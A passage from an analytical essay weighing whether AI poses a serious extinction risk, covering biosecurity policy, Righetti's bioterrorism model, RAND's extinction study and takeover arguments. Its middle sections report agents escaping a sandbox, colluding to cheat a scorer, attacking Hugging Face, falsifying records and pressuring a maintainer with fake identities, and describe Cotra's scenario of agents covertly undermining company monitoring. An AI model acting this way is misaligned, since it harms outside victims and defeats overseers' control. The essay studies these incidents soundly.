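H.R. 10197 was introduced only on 31 August and referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). H.R. 3029 has got further, probably because it would require much less of industry. The House passed it on 20 July after its manager, Brian Babin, assured members that it "does not create a new regulatory regime" (Congressional Record, *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, 2026). It would authorise $5 million a year for NIST's research. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee on 21 July, according to BillTrack50.

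The signatories wanted a law this session. NTI now hopes that the sponsors will merge S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 and that Congress will pass the combined bill early in its next term, which begins in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The Commerce Department would then have another year to write the rules, so compulsory screening across the American market is unlikely before 2028.

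### Detecting an outbreak

If prevention fails, the damage depends heavily on how soon somebody notices the attack. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, infections in some places doubled about every three days. At that rate, an outbreak grows about 25-fold in two weeks, so health authorities who notice it two weeks earlier face about one twenty-fifth as many cases.

The International Health Regulations legally require a government to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of concluding that an event may be an international emergency. The WHO can't punish a government that fails to do so, and reporting also depends on the country's doctors noticing the outbreak. The United States left the WHO in January 2026.

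Most disease surveillance still depends on sick people going to a doctor who orders the right test. Some countries also test sewage, which can reveal an infection before many people seek treatment, but most of this testing is for diseases chosen in advance. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample can detect a new pathogen, but it costs more and few places do it routinely.

In 2021, the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security found that BioWatch, a system of air samplers set up after the anthrax letters of 2001, operated in only 22 of the 50 states and could detect fewer than half of the biological agents known to be threats. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the country's whole system of biosecurity governance "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats.

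Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues at Harvard treat COVID-19 as a stress test that exposed failures in disease monitoring in *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026). They want systems that are always ready, instead of ones that governments assemble during an emergency. The title refers to the idea that an enemy has less reason to attack a country that can withstand the attack. Resilience might not deter someone who wants to kill everyone and doesn't care about the odds of success, but it would still reduce deaths.

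### Vaccines, protective equipment and clean air

Vaccine development was the most successful part of the COVID-19 response. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Moderna began testing a vaccine in people about nine weeks later. American regulators first authorised a vaccine on 11 December, eleven months after the genome was published. CEPI, an international vaccine fund, wants to cut that time to 100 days.

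Even a vaccine that takes 100 days may be too slow to contain an outbreak on its own. If cases doubled every three days, one case would become more than 8 billion after 33 doublings, or about 100 days. A real epidemic would slow down long before that, as it ran out of people to infect and the rest stayed at home. But because early growth can be so fast, much depends on measures that work against any airborne disease from the first day, such as good masks and clean air.

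Governments were badly short of masks when the COVID-19 pandemic began. In March 2020, American officials estimated that the country had about 1% of the 3.5 billion respirators (close-fitting masks that filter out fine particles) it would need in a severe pandemic. Good respirators last for years in storage, so this is one of the easier gaps in biosecurity to close.

Clean indoor air is even further behind. Filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps could protect people against diseases that nobody has identified yet, without people having to change their behaviour. ASHRAE, the American engineering society that writes ventilation standards, published a standard for infectious aerosols in 2023. It is voluntary unless a local authority adopts it, and engineers designed the ventilation in most buildings for comfort and odour control.

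Official reviews of the wider response reach similar conclusions. In January 2022, the US Government Accountability Office put the health department's leadership of public health emergencies on its list of high-risk government activities. Britain's COVID-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had been ill prepared and had planned for the wrong pandemic, influenza. Some capacity has shrunk since then. In August 2025, the US health department began cancelling 22 mRNA vaccine development projects worth nearly $500 million. Vaccines of this type were the first ready in 2020.

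Gronvall told *Science* that synthesis screening is only one of many tools, and that governments should spend more on vaccines and hospital readiness. Unlike screening, these also help in a natural pandemic.

### Whether defences will keep pace

All these findings describe defences built with little help from advanced AI. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in July 2025 that much better attackers would face much better defences. He was replying to *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In the worse of its two endings, a superintelligence kills nearly everyone in 2030, mainly with engineered diseases.

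Buterin's main objection is that the attacker in this ending becomes almost all-powerful while everyone else's defences hardly improve. In the same scenario, AI has already cured most diseases and is rapidly transforming industry. He argues that a civilisation that can do this can also put filters, lamps and virus sensors in its buildings. Even the second-best AI in that world would be good enough to help install them.

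He also roughly estimates that cleaner air might cut transmission fourfold. People who learn at once that they are infected can isolate, which might cut it another threefold, and strengthening the immune defences of the airways might cut it by a further factor of 1.5. Together, these measures might cut transmission 18-fold. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so even measles would barely spread. None of these measures needs a vaccine designed for the particular disease.

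The weak point of these measures is how widely they are used. Suppose they reduce transmission 18-fold wherever people have them, and do nothing elsewhere. For a disease that each person passes to three others, they would have to cover about 71% of transmission before the outbreak began to shrink. For one that each person passes to fifteen others, they would have to cover about 99%. Most of the technology for clean air already exists, but hardly anyone has installed it. Buterin doesn't assume that the defences will be built without deliberate effort, and has spent years urging people to develop defensive technology first.

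His argument also works better against *AI 2027* than against the misuse version of the extinction argument, because it relies on an industrial boom that would make the defences cheap and quick to install. Someone who misused a model in 2028 would face whatever filters, masks and laboratories existed then, and superintelligence may not have produced that boom yet.

*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* focuses on this earlier period. It argues that nobody in 2026 could make a disease that kills everyone, because the science doesn't exist yet. Without AI, people would probably learn how within a century. If AI compresses a century of progress into a decade, they would know how by 2036, even if every model refused to help with weapons. Governments would then have ten years to prepare instead of a hundred.

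Whether new knowledge would raise the risk to 10% or only to 0.001% depends very much on whether it helps attack or defence more. The essay treats this balance as irrelevant because the risk would rise from about zero to something above zero either way. It is right that the risk would rise, but the extinction argument requires a risk of 10%.

One reader who disagreed with the essay asked why biology should be different from software, where companies used Claude Mythos to repair flaws before attackers had anything as good. Another suggested steering AI towards defence, for example by training it to monitor for outbreaks and early signs of a weapons project. That reader didn't expect this to solve the problem permanently, but thought it could hold it off for a long time.

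The comparison with software leaves out how long physical defences take to build. A software company can send a repair to a billion devices overnight, but ventilation systems and mask stockpiles take much longer, and a new vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. Governments pay for most of these defences, usually only after a disaster. One of the essay's readers thinks the United States is worse prepared for a pandemic now than before COVID-19, because health authorities have less public trust and smaller budgets.

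Even a cheap and popular measure like the screening policy can be slow to arrive. Christine Wormuth, NTI's president, wrote in June that advancing tools "continue to outpace safeguards". OpenAI gave its first "high" rating for biological risk a month before the missed deadline, and Anthropic's close call over Mythos 5 came five months before the White House published the policy.

The pessimists have the better case for the next several years. AI can improve an attacker's knowledge as soon as a company releases a model, while most of the defences that would offset this require construction and public money. Buterin's argument becomes stronger later, provided that people build those defences in the meantime.

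### How far the weakness is established

The evidence that biosecurity is weak is strongest for detection and response. COVID-19 tested both, and official reviews in more than one country found serious failures. Some of the capacity built since then has been lost. Legal requirements for screening are weak, but many large suppliers screen anyway, and the new American policy should improve screening by late 2027. Model safeguards vary too much to judge as a group. Experts now need hours to get past a few companies' filters, while an altered open-weight model may have none. Forecasters expect safeguards and compulsory screening together would remove much of the risk that AI adds.

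These reviews assessed whether governments could have saved more lives in a pandemic that more than 99% of people survived. The second premise of the extinction argument, however, is that the defences are too weak to stop an attack capable of killing everyone. A government that handled the pandemic badly may still be able to close its borders, hand out masks and keep some of its population away from the disease.

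## Who or what would carry out such an attack

Weak defences lead to deaths only if someone or something attacks, and the short version of the argument leaves out the attacker. There is a long historical record of human attackers but only a few incidents involving AI systems, nearly all from 2026.

### Groups and states that sought such weapons

Terrorists have rarely tried biological weapons, and their attempts have killed few people. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), cites a database of 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Only 130 involved biological agents, and 26 of those succeeded. Biological attacks killed nine people between 1970 and 2019. Five of them died from the anthrax letters of 2001, and the main suspect was an anthrax researcher.

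Most of these attackers wanted something that required other people to stay alive. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon made 751 people ill with salmonella because they hoped to win a county election. The leader of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, preached that the world would soon end, but he expected his followers to survive. The cult spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, by Righetti's figures, but its biological attacks failed.

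Perhaps the closest anyone has come to planning extinction was in 1972, when two college students in Chicago wanted to kill nearly everyone with disease. Even they wanted a chosen few, including themselves, to survive and repopulate the world. Members of their group went to the police.

Governments have had far more capability than non-state groups. Righetti gives estimates of about $35 billion for the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme and $700 million for the American one. But a government that released a contagious disease would risk infecting its own population, and an enemy that traced the attack could retaliate. A 1972 treaty bans biological weapons, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing. Rhodesia's chemical and biological programme killed hundreds of people in the 1970s, so governments will sometimes use such weapons when they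 think they can control the effects. No government is known to have wanted to kill everyone. The greater danger from states is probably an accident, or a war in which a losing government stops caring about the consequences.

Terrorist organisations have some of the same reasons for restraint. According to Righetti, Al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person. Righetti suggests that a contagious disease is unattractive because it could kill the attackers' own side. Most terrorists also want attention for a cause, which is much easier to get with a bomb.

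These reasons are weaker for someone who acts alone and has no side to protect. Some doomsday cults and extreme environmentalists think the world would be better without people, and an attacker who wants attention might choose an epidemic because nobody has caused one before. Nearly all the experts Righetti interviewed considered the motive exceptionally rare, but several still thought someone might try once in a generation.

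### How often a lone attacker might try

Righetti's estimates cover only individuals and groups of up to five people who take no orders from a state or a terrorist organisation. He estimates the chance that such people cause an epidemic, which he defines as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He estimates how often they would try by comparing them with other kinds of violent people. The table shows the results.

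| Basis of the estimate | Attempts per million people per year |
|---|---|
| Past attempts to obtain biological and similar weapons (science graduates) | about 0.01 |
| Analogy with plots to assassinate US presidents | about 0.1 |
| People with relevant extreme beliefs, and how often extremists act | at least 0.00002 to 0.01 |
| Survey of experts and forecasters (biologists with laboratory PhDs) | at most 1 to 100 |
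| Survey of experts and forecasters (science graduates) | at most 0.01 to 100 |

The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of five million. Righetti gives the survey little weight because some answers were so high that he suspects people misread the question. He settles on 0.3 attempts per million people a year for biologists with laboratory PhDs, 0.03 for other science graduates and 0.01 for everyone else. He thinks the first two of these estimates could each be ten times too high or too low.

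The historical record probably misses many attempts, because police don't have to publish plots they stop. Public sources list about eight incidents in the US this century involving the poison ricin. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it, over 30 times the rate in public sources. Interest in a weapon can also come in waves, as people copy an attack they saw in the news. COVID-19 doesn't seem to have started such a wave of interest in biological weapons within al-Qaeda or Islamic State.

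No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic, but this is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Righetti estimates the chance of a terrorist causing one without AI help at 0.15% a year. If the chance were 30 times higher, or 4.5% a year, there would still be about a 25% chance of thirty years passing without such an epidemic.

### Why rare intentions still matter

Bostrom would argue that an attempt becomes likely once enough people have the means, so the danger is not negligible even at these rates.

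Righetti's model quantifies this reply. It multiplies the number of people who could carry out the work by the share who would try in a given year and by the chance that an attempt causes an epidemic. He estimates that about 89,000 people have the ability now. In his main scenario, AI raises the share of science graduates who could do the laboratory work from 1% to 11% and helps them plan, which increases the number of capable people to about 981,000.

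The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the yearly risk rises only about sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are not biologists and Righetti assumes that non-biologists are less likely to attempt an attack. He also assumes that better odds of success would tempt more people, so he doubles the rate of attempts among non-biologists. Without that doubling, his other central estimates would give a risk of about 0.7% a year instead of 1.05%.

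| Scenario | Chance of an epidemic in a year | 90% range | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra help from AI | 0.15% | 0.02% to 1.4% | 1.5% |
| AI helps with laboratory work and planning | 1.05% | 0.15% to 12.75% | 10% |
| AI also helps to identify dangerous viruses | 1.3% | 0.17% to 14.63% | 12% |

The last column assumes the same risk every year. In the middle row, Righetti gives each attempt a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, so his figures imply about a 5% chance each year, and about a 42% chance over ten years, that a capable person makes an attempt. The reply is therefore a good answer to anyone who thinks an attack is unlikely because few people intend one.

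The 1.05% in the middle row happens to equal the annual hazard that would produce a 10% risk of extinction within a decade. But Righetti's estimate is for an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people, or about one in 800,000 of those now alive. His model would give a 10% risk of extinction only if every such epidemic killed everyone. He expects a typical one to kill about 2.5 million people. In the scenario with the most AI help, the top of his range is 100 million deaths, a little over 1% of humanity. He takes these death tolls mostly from natural epidemics, so they are weak evidence of how many people would die from a disease designed to kill everyone.

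The ten-year range in the middle row is very wide, from 1.5% to 74%. Six experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimate for the same scenario was 0.6% a year. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks because they had seen Righetti's reasoning before answering. Some of them gave ranges that didn't overlap.

The scenario also assumes a larger effect from AI than researchers have shown in public. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices found no such effect, although it was too small to rule one out. Righetti's figures leave out new safeguards, which would lower the risk, but they also leave out larger groups and states, so he suggests treating the figures as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI. He concludes that the danger "demands action, but not overreaction".

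### Access through open-weight models

How many people gain these abilities depends on which models they can use without safeguards. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, then by the middle of 2027 anyone will be able to download one that is about as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra. DeepSeek's open-weight model already scores nearly as well as closed models on virology questions.

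Since users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, its developer may try to keep it from learning dangerous material. Moonshot, a Chinese company, did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyberattack material from its training data. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this cut the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The company's previous model had scored 33%.

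The removal lowered the model's score by about a tenth, much less than the improvement from one version to the next. Hacking uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming, so it is probably hard to remove without making the model worse at programming. Dangerous biology may be easier to remove because more of it depends on specialised knowledge. Righetti lists filtering the training data among the measures that could substantially reduce biological risk. Someone with the weights could still try to teach the model what the developer left out, but they would need the data and the skill.

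Open-weight models also help defenders. After OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face asked the leading closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests as dangerous. It then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to work out what had happened. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, objects to accounts that call this a successful defence, because the attack was already over and GLM-5.2 didn't identify the culprit. Still, it is a disadvantage of closed models that their safeguards can stop a victim from investigating an attack.

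### AI systems that attacked without instructions

No human attacker was involved in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI was testing several models on hacking exercises. The models had fewer safeguards than its public products and ran on systems meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI ran many agents, which are copies of a model that work through a long task on their own. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the restrictions, broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

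The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated what the agents were trying to do. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unapproved message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They had already found a way to produce correct answers without solving the exercises, but they expected the automatic scorer to reject those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. OpenAI says its version of the scorer didn't make the check they were worried about, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

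OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training, which had rewarded similar cheating. The exercises were also extremely hard. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

A second incident came to light on 28 July at the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

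AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched the cyber safeguards off. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't thought that necessary. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise appear to the agent to have no legitimate solution. But Mythos 5 also acted this way in runs with the instructions it needed, so the mistake doesn't fully explain the behavior.

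In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in a simulated environment to test whether the model had simply taken everything for a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were not real people, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. This is more worrying than an honest misunderstanding, because better information about who is real would not reliably stop the behaviour.

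How often models do this depends heavily on the conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unauthorised actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. Anthropic also searched about 481 million of its own transcripts and found four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems, and no others as severe (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). In all four, testers had wrongly told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. Neither count gives the rate for ordinary use, because AISI's exercise was unusually likely to provoke an attack and only 9.2 million of Anthropic's transcripts showed possible signs of internet access.

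Better supervision would probably have stopped much of this. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American in *AI agents went rogue again* that the incidents had different causes, but "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored". OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. When OpenAI later gave a model the same instructions and software as the public version, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold.

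These incidents show that AI systems can do serious harm that nobody asked for. That is a large part of the loss-of-control version of the argument, and many people would have called it speculation in the early 2020s. But in each case the agent attacked to complete or cheat on a test. Killing everyone would not help an agent whose only goal is to pass a test, and no investigator has reported an agent with the goal of harming humanity.

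### What future systems would want

A person could also give an AI the aim of destroying humanity. In 2023, an anonymous programmer gave that aim to an agent called ChaosGPT, which did little more than search the web and post on Twitter. Many more people would type such an instruction as a joke than would spend months on a weapon, so historical rates of terrorism may underestimate how often a capable agent would be told to do this. The danger depends on whether the agent obeys and how much it can do without human help.

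Without such a person, the loss-of-control version also needs an argument that future systems would have aims that last beyond a single task, and that they would treat people's survival as an obstacle to those aims or give it no weight. The incidents don't establish either claim.

Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the independent investigation, thinks the Hugging Face attack was a step in that direction. Six months earlier, a typical case of cheating was one agent altering a test or looking up the answers. In this attack, more than a thousand agents cooperated and tried to tamper with the record of their actions. Some took risks with their own tasks to help the others. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra writes that, compared with the earlier cases, this feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

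She expects that within about six months, agents will be able to run secretly inside an AI company for a long time. They could then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models as the company builds them. As the company hands more of its work to AI, the agents could take control of the company, and governments and armies might by then depend on its systems.

Her "50%" is an impression of distance, not a probability. The forecast also extends a trend from very few incidents, and a system capable of hiding inside a company would not necessarily try to. One reader of the essay doubts that "rogue agency" is the right description, suggesting that the system may just be trying very hard to complete its task and using secret messages and false records because they help. If so, developers could reduce the danger by rewarding agents for stopping when a task is impossible, which OpenAI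 says it has begun to do.

The evidence mostly fits the reader's explanation. Greenblatt found that deceiving people rarely seemed to be the agents' goal, and that they falsified records mainly to fool the scorer. But OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect passwords and access for the group. That is a small example of the shift Cotra fears, from finishing a task to gaining power useful for many purposes. It happened within days, and nobody had deliberately trained the agents to do it.

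The limited damage doesn't settle the disagreement either. The economist Tyler Cowen found the mildness of the incident somewhat reassuring. *Highlights* compares his reaction to that of a cancer patient who takes comfort because the first symptom is only a cough. Later attacks could do much more damage, as the comparison suggests, but it gives no reason to think that the attackers' aims would change from cheating on tests to killing people.

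Even Cotra's scenario ends with AI systems in control, which does not necessarily mean that everyone is dead. An AI system would need electricity, repairs and new computer chips to keep running, and people still provide all of these. Until machines could do that work, killing everyone would also shut the system down, so a system with the goal of staying in operation would have a strong reason to keep people alive even after it took control.

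## Whether an attack could kill every human

A person who wants everybody dead has no reason to spare the people who run the power stations, and neither would an AI system that could run the stations itself. Either attacker would still have to reach every human. The fourth premise of the argument from attack and defence is that an attacker could do this, and most critics think the argument fails at that premise.

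An attack that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 80 million people alive. In a 2025 review of the research, *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh called total extinction "a very high bar", even for several of the known threats in combination. A catastrophe would have to kill nearly everyone in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children.

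### RAND's three scenarios

The most direct study of whether an attack could kill every human is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon for RAND, an American research organisation. Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the three began as sceptics. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because they thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered, and they set out to disprove it.

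RAND's "On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence" examines whether an AI could kill every human through nuclear war, disease, or deliberate heating of the planet (malicious geoengineering). It doesn't cover whether an AI would try. A global catastrophe or the collapse of society doesn't count as success.

The RAND team concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to kill everyone. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads between them. Even if an AI launched them all, the explosions couldn't hit everyone, and there are too few warheads to make all the world's farmland radioactive. The fires would also produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the team as finding "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

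Part of that verdict depends on today's safeguards. According to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), the RAND team thought that strict controls now prevent an AI from causing a nuclear launch, but that this could change if governments gave AI a role in the decision. The conclusion about survivors doesn't depend on those controls. The worst estimate in ÓhÉigeartaigh's review is that a war between Russia and the United States could kill over 5 billion people, mainly through famine, and leave around 3 billion alive. Other modellers expect much less smoke and a milder outcome.

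The team was less reassuring about disease. Vermeer writes that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, and a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000. But he thinks an attacker could probably kill an even larger share. The main obstacle is that communities would isolate themselves once they knew the disease was spreading, and the attacker would somehow have to kill them too. The team couldn't determine whether this scenario is a likely extinction risk, and couldn't rule it out.

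Isolation is a serious obstacle to killing everyone because it protects whole groups. If 800,000 people survived only because they happened to be resistant, and they were spread evenly across the world's population, a town of 10,000 would have one survivor. A community that had kept the disease out would still have its families, farms and skills. Isolation has worked before, at least on islands. In 1918, American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine and had no deaths from the influenza pandemic, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people.

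The third scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming, even if AI accelerated it, would leave some regions habitable, such as those near the poles. But the team found that enough of certain industrial gases, which trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, could make the whole planet uninhabitable, and called this "a true extinction threat". An attacker would have to hide manufacturing on an enormous scale from international monitors, and the team found it unclear what AI would contribute.

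The fact that people are widely scattered does not by itself rule out extinction in this scenario, because everyone depends on the atmosphere. But the scenario has little to do with weak biosecurity, and hacking would be only a small part of it, so the evidence about virology tests and unpatched software is almost no help in estimating how likely it is.

### What RAND's conclusion means for the 10%

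The RAND team identified four things an AI would need to succeed in any of the scenarios. It would need the objective of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, and the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep operating without people to maintain it, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had collapsed. The team thought somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

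They concluded that extinction would be immensely hard, but not impossible, to bring about, and that it could not happen by accident in any of their scenarios. Vermeer opposes halting AI development as a precaution, because people would lose large benefits to avoid a very uncertain disaster. He instead favors reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, improving disease surveillance and funding AI safety research.

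The study gives no probability, and "immensely hard but not impossible" could mean one in ten or one in a million. It can't refute a 10% estimate, but it does show how much someone who gives one has to explain. Multiplying small probabilities for each of the four requirements would repeat the multiple-stage fallacy, because an AI that could run factories without people would probably also be good at deception. This reasoning doesn't extend to the objective, because a very capable system might not have the goal of killing anyone.

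In the misuse version, a person supplies the objective, but the last requirement is harder to meet. Someone who released a disease in 2028 would depend on the same transport, electricity and helpers as everyone else, and would lose them as society collapsed. A small group could therefore start a disaster but have no means of killing the people who survived it.

### What past diseases can show

RAND left open whether disease could kill every human. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the probability of extinction from a biological attack is far lower than prominent estimates imply. In *Exaggerating the risks* (2023), he examines the case made by another philosopher, Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2100 at one in thirty. Thorstad argues that Ord mostly lists frightening facts that sceptics already accept, and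 never shows that they could lead to anything close to the end of humanity.

The historical evidence supports Thorstad's view. The great plagues killed between a quarter and a half of the people in the regions they struck, and civilisation there recovered. Thorstad found only one confirmed case of disease wiping out a mammal species, a rat that lived on a single remote island. The US government commissioned a thousand-page study of the risks from research that makes pathogens more dangerous. The worst outcome the study modelled was 80 million deaths, or about 1% of humanity.

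The Soviet biological weapons programme had 9,000 scientists at its height, but Thorstad quotes a leading expert who judged that, as far as anyone can tell, it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of even one battle. Ord describes the programme's size and accidents but not this failure. He also says that Aum Shinrikyo wanted to destroy humanity, which Thorstad says is false. ÓhÉigeartaigh says the cult wanted to kill everyone except its own few thousand members, who would be about as many people as Vermeer thinks the species needs to recover.

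In the worst example in ÓhÉigeartaigh's review, epidemics of European diseases killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. The survivors' descendants are alive today. The same death rate worldwide would leave about 800 million people.

Thorstad also objects more generally to how people choose very small probabilities. A figure like one in 10,000 sounds modest, so people may accept it without much argument, but the true probability of an unlikely event might be one in 10 billion. He thinks anyone who proposes the larger figure has to give reasons for it, and that Ord hasn't.

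The best answer to Thorstad came from a reader of the essay, who pointed out that Ord's estimate runs to 2100 and that biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than biology in 2023. Nobody can have empirical evidence of that yet, whether the danger turns out to be large or small.

This answer is right about the limits of the historical record, since nobody designed past plagues or tried to make them kill everyone. Some of the expert opinion that Thorstad cites may also be out of date. He quotes a study that treats the design of radically new pathogens as a myth, but AI has since designed working genomes for harmless viruses, although from a well-studied starting point. ÓhÉigeartaigh also reports that in 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research towards one kind of synthetic organism that doesn't yet exist, because they thought it might be dangerous on an unprecedented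 scale.

But the answer doesn't justify a particular number. If nobody can have evidence about the biology of 2085, the risk could be one in thirty or one in thirty thousand. The answer is also weaker for a claim about 2036, which leaves much less time for unknown technology to appear, unless AI compresses decades of research into a few years. Ord's figure also covers existential catastrophes that leave survivors, so even someone who accepts it should give a lower figure for extinction.

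I think Thorstad is right that the published case for a high probability of extinction is thin, and I agree with the reader that past diseases can't show that the probability is tiny. Most specialists who have tried to estimate the probability have reached a view close to Thorstad's. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who called the chance of full extinction from an engineered disease "extremely low" but did not rule it out.

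### Five kinds of route to extinction

Disease is only one route to extinction, and people who warn of extinction often struggle to describe the others. ABC News reports that Jacob Coxon, whose resignation started the argument in September, said he needed to get better at explaining how AI would end humanity, but that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, dismissed the doomsday arguments as science fiction that helps AI companies recruit.

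*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could be involved in killing almost everyone into five categories, which cover every possible case. In one, nobody intended to kill. In the other four, the intention belonged to a state, an institution, an individual or small group, or an AI. An intention to kill only some people counts if the killing then spreads to almost everyone. Each category comes with an invented story.

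| Who intended to kill | What happens in the story | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines take over the economy and politics, and farming stops being profitable | Most of the remaining people starve |
| States | Automated military responses escalate into a world war | Almost all humans die |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight governments, and one company releases a disease | Most humans die |
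| Individuals | Groups that want humanity gone attack with the help of AI | Most or all humans die |
| An AI system | AI takes power and builds an economy that doesn't need people | The remaining humans are killed |

Only the last story clearly ends in extinction. Critch and Tsimerman define omnicide as the death of all or almost all humans. That definition is reasonable for people who want to prevent such disasters, but it can include outcomes with millions of survivors. In the story about institutions, the company has a vaccine for its own staff.

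Anyone who gives a total of 10% can use the classification as a checklist, since they should be able to say roughly how much of that total belongs in each row. It doesn't help with the size of the shares, because Critch and Tsimerman offer the stories as possibilities, without probabilities. The argument from attack and defence covers four of the rows: states, institutions and individuals in the misuse version, and AI systems in the loss-of-control version.

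The first row contradicts RAND less than it seems to. RAND's team thought extinction implausible unless somebody was aiming for it, but they studied three ways of killing people, while the first row describes people losing their income, their votes and eventually their food supply over several years. A model's skill at hacking or virology is no evidence for that scenario, which depends on robots taking over nearly all work and on governments giving them legal rights.

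### An AI that already has control

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on these risks, published a reply to RAND in June 2025. It criticised RAND's team for assuming that an AI far cleverer than the team would limit itself to three methods the team had thought of. Its more important criticism was that an AI would not need to kill everyone in one attack. People who seize power rarely kill all their subjects, but show enough force to end resistance and can then do what they like.

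The reply uses the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 as an example. About 1,150 people died, roughly one in 8,000 of the country's 9 million people, and the Netherlands surrendered. The same share of the world's population today would be about a million people. If the comparison holds, a disaster that left 99.99% of people alive could still be the decisive step towards extinction, because an AI that had gained permanent control would have unlimited time to kill the survivors by any method it chose.

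The comparison is weaker than it first appears, because Germany had an army ready to occupy the country and most Dutch people expected to survive the surrender. People who believed that surrender meant death would have much more reason to keep fighting, though an AI might hide its intentions. One reader objected that the reply changes the question, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to ways of killing everyone. That's true, but the reply still points to a gap in the study. Isolated communities are a great obstacle to an attacker who has to act before the world responds, but would be a much smaller one to a ruler with no deadline and no opposition.

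This supports the loss-of-control version of the argument but gives almost no support to the misuse version. A lone attacker who releases a disease would not govern the survivors, and may well be dead or in prison. The exception would be a person or small group that used AI to take over the world, which is much more ambitious than a terrorist attack.

The reply also doesn't show when extinction would happen. An AI with unlimited time may kill everyone in ten years, in a thousand or never, so the reply supports a claim that AI will eventually cause extinction more than a claim about the next decade. Once an AI has unlimited time, an existential catastrophe has already happened, even if 8 billion people are still alive.

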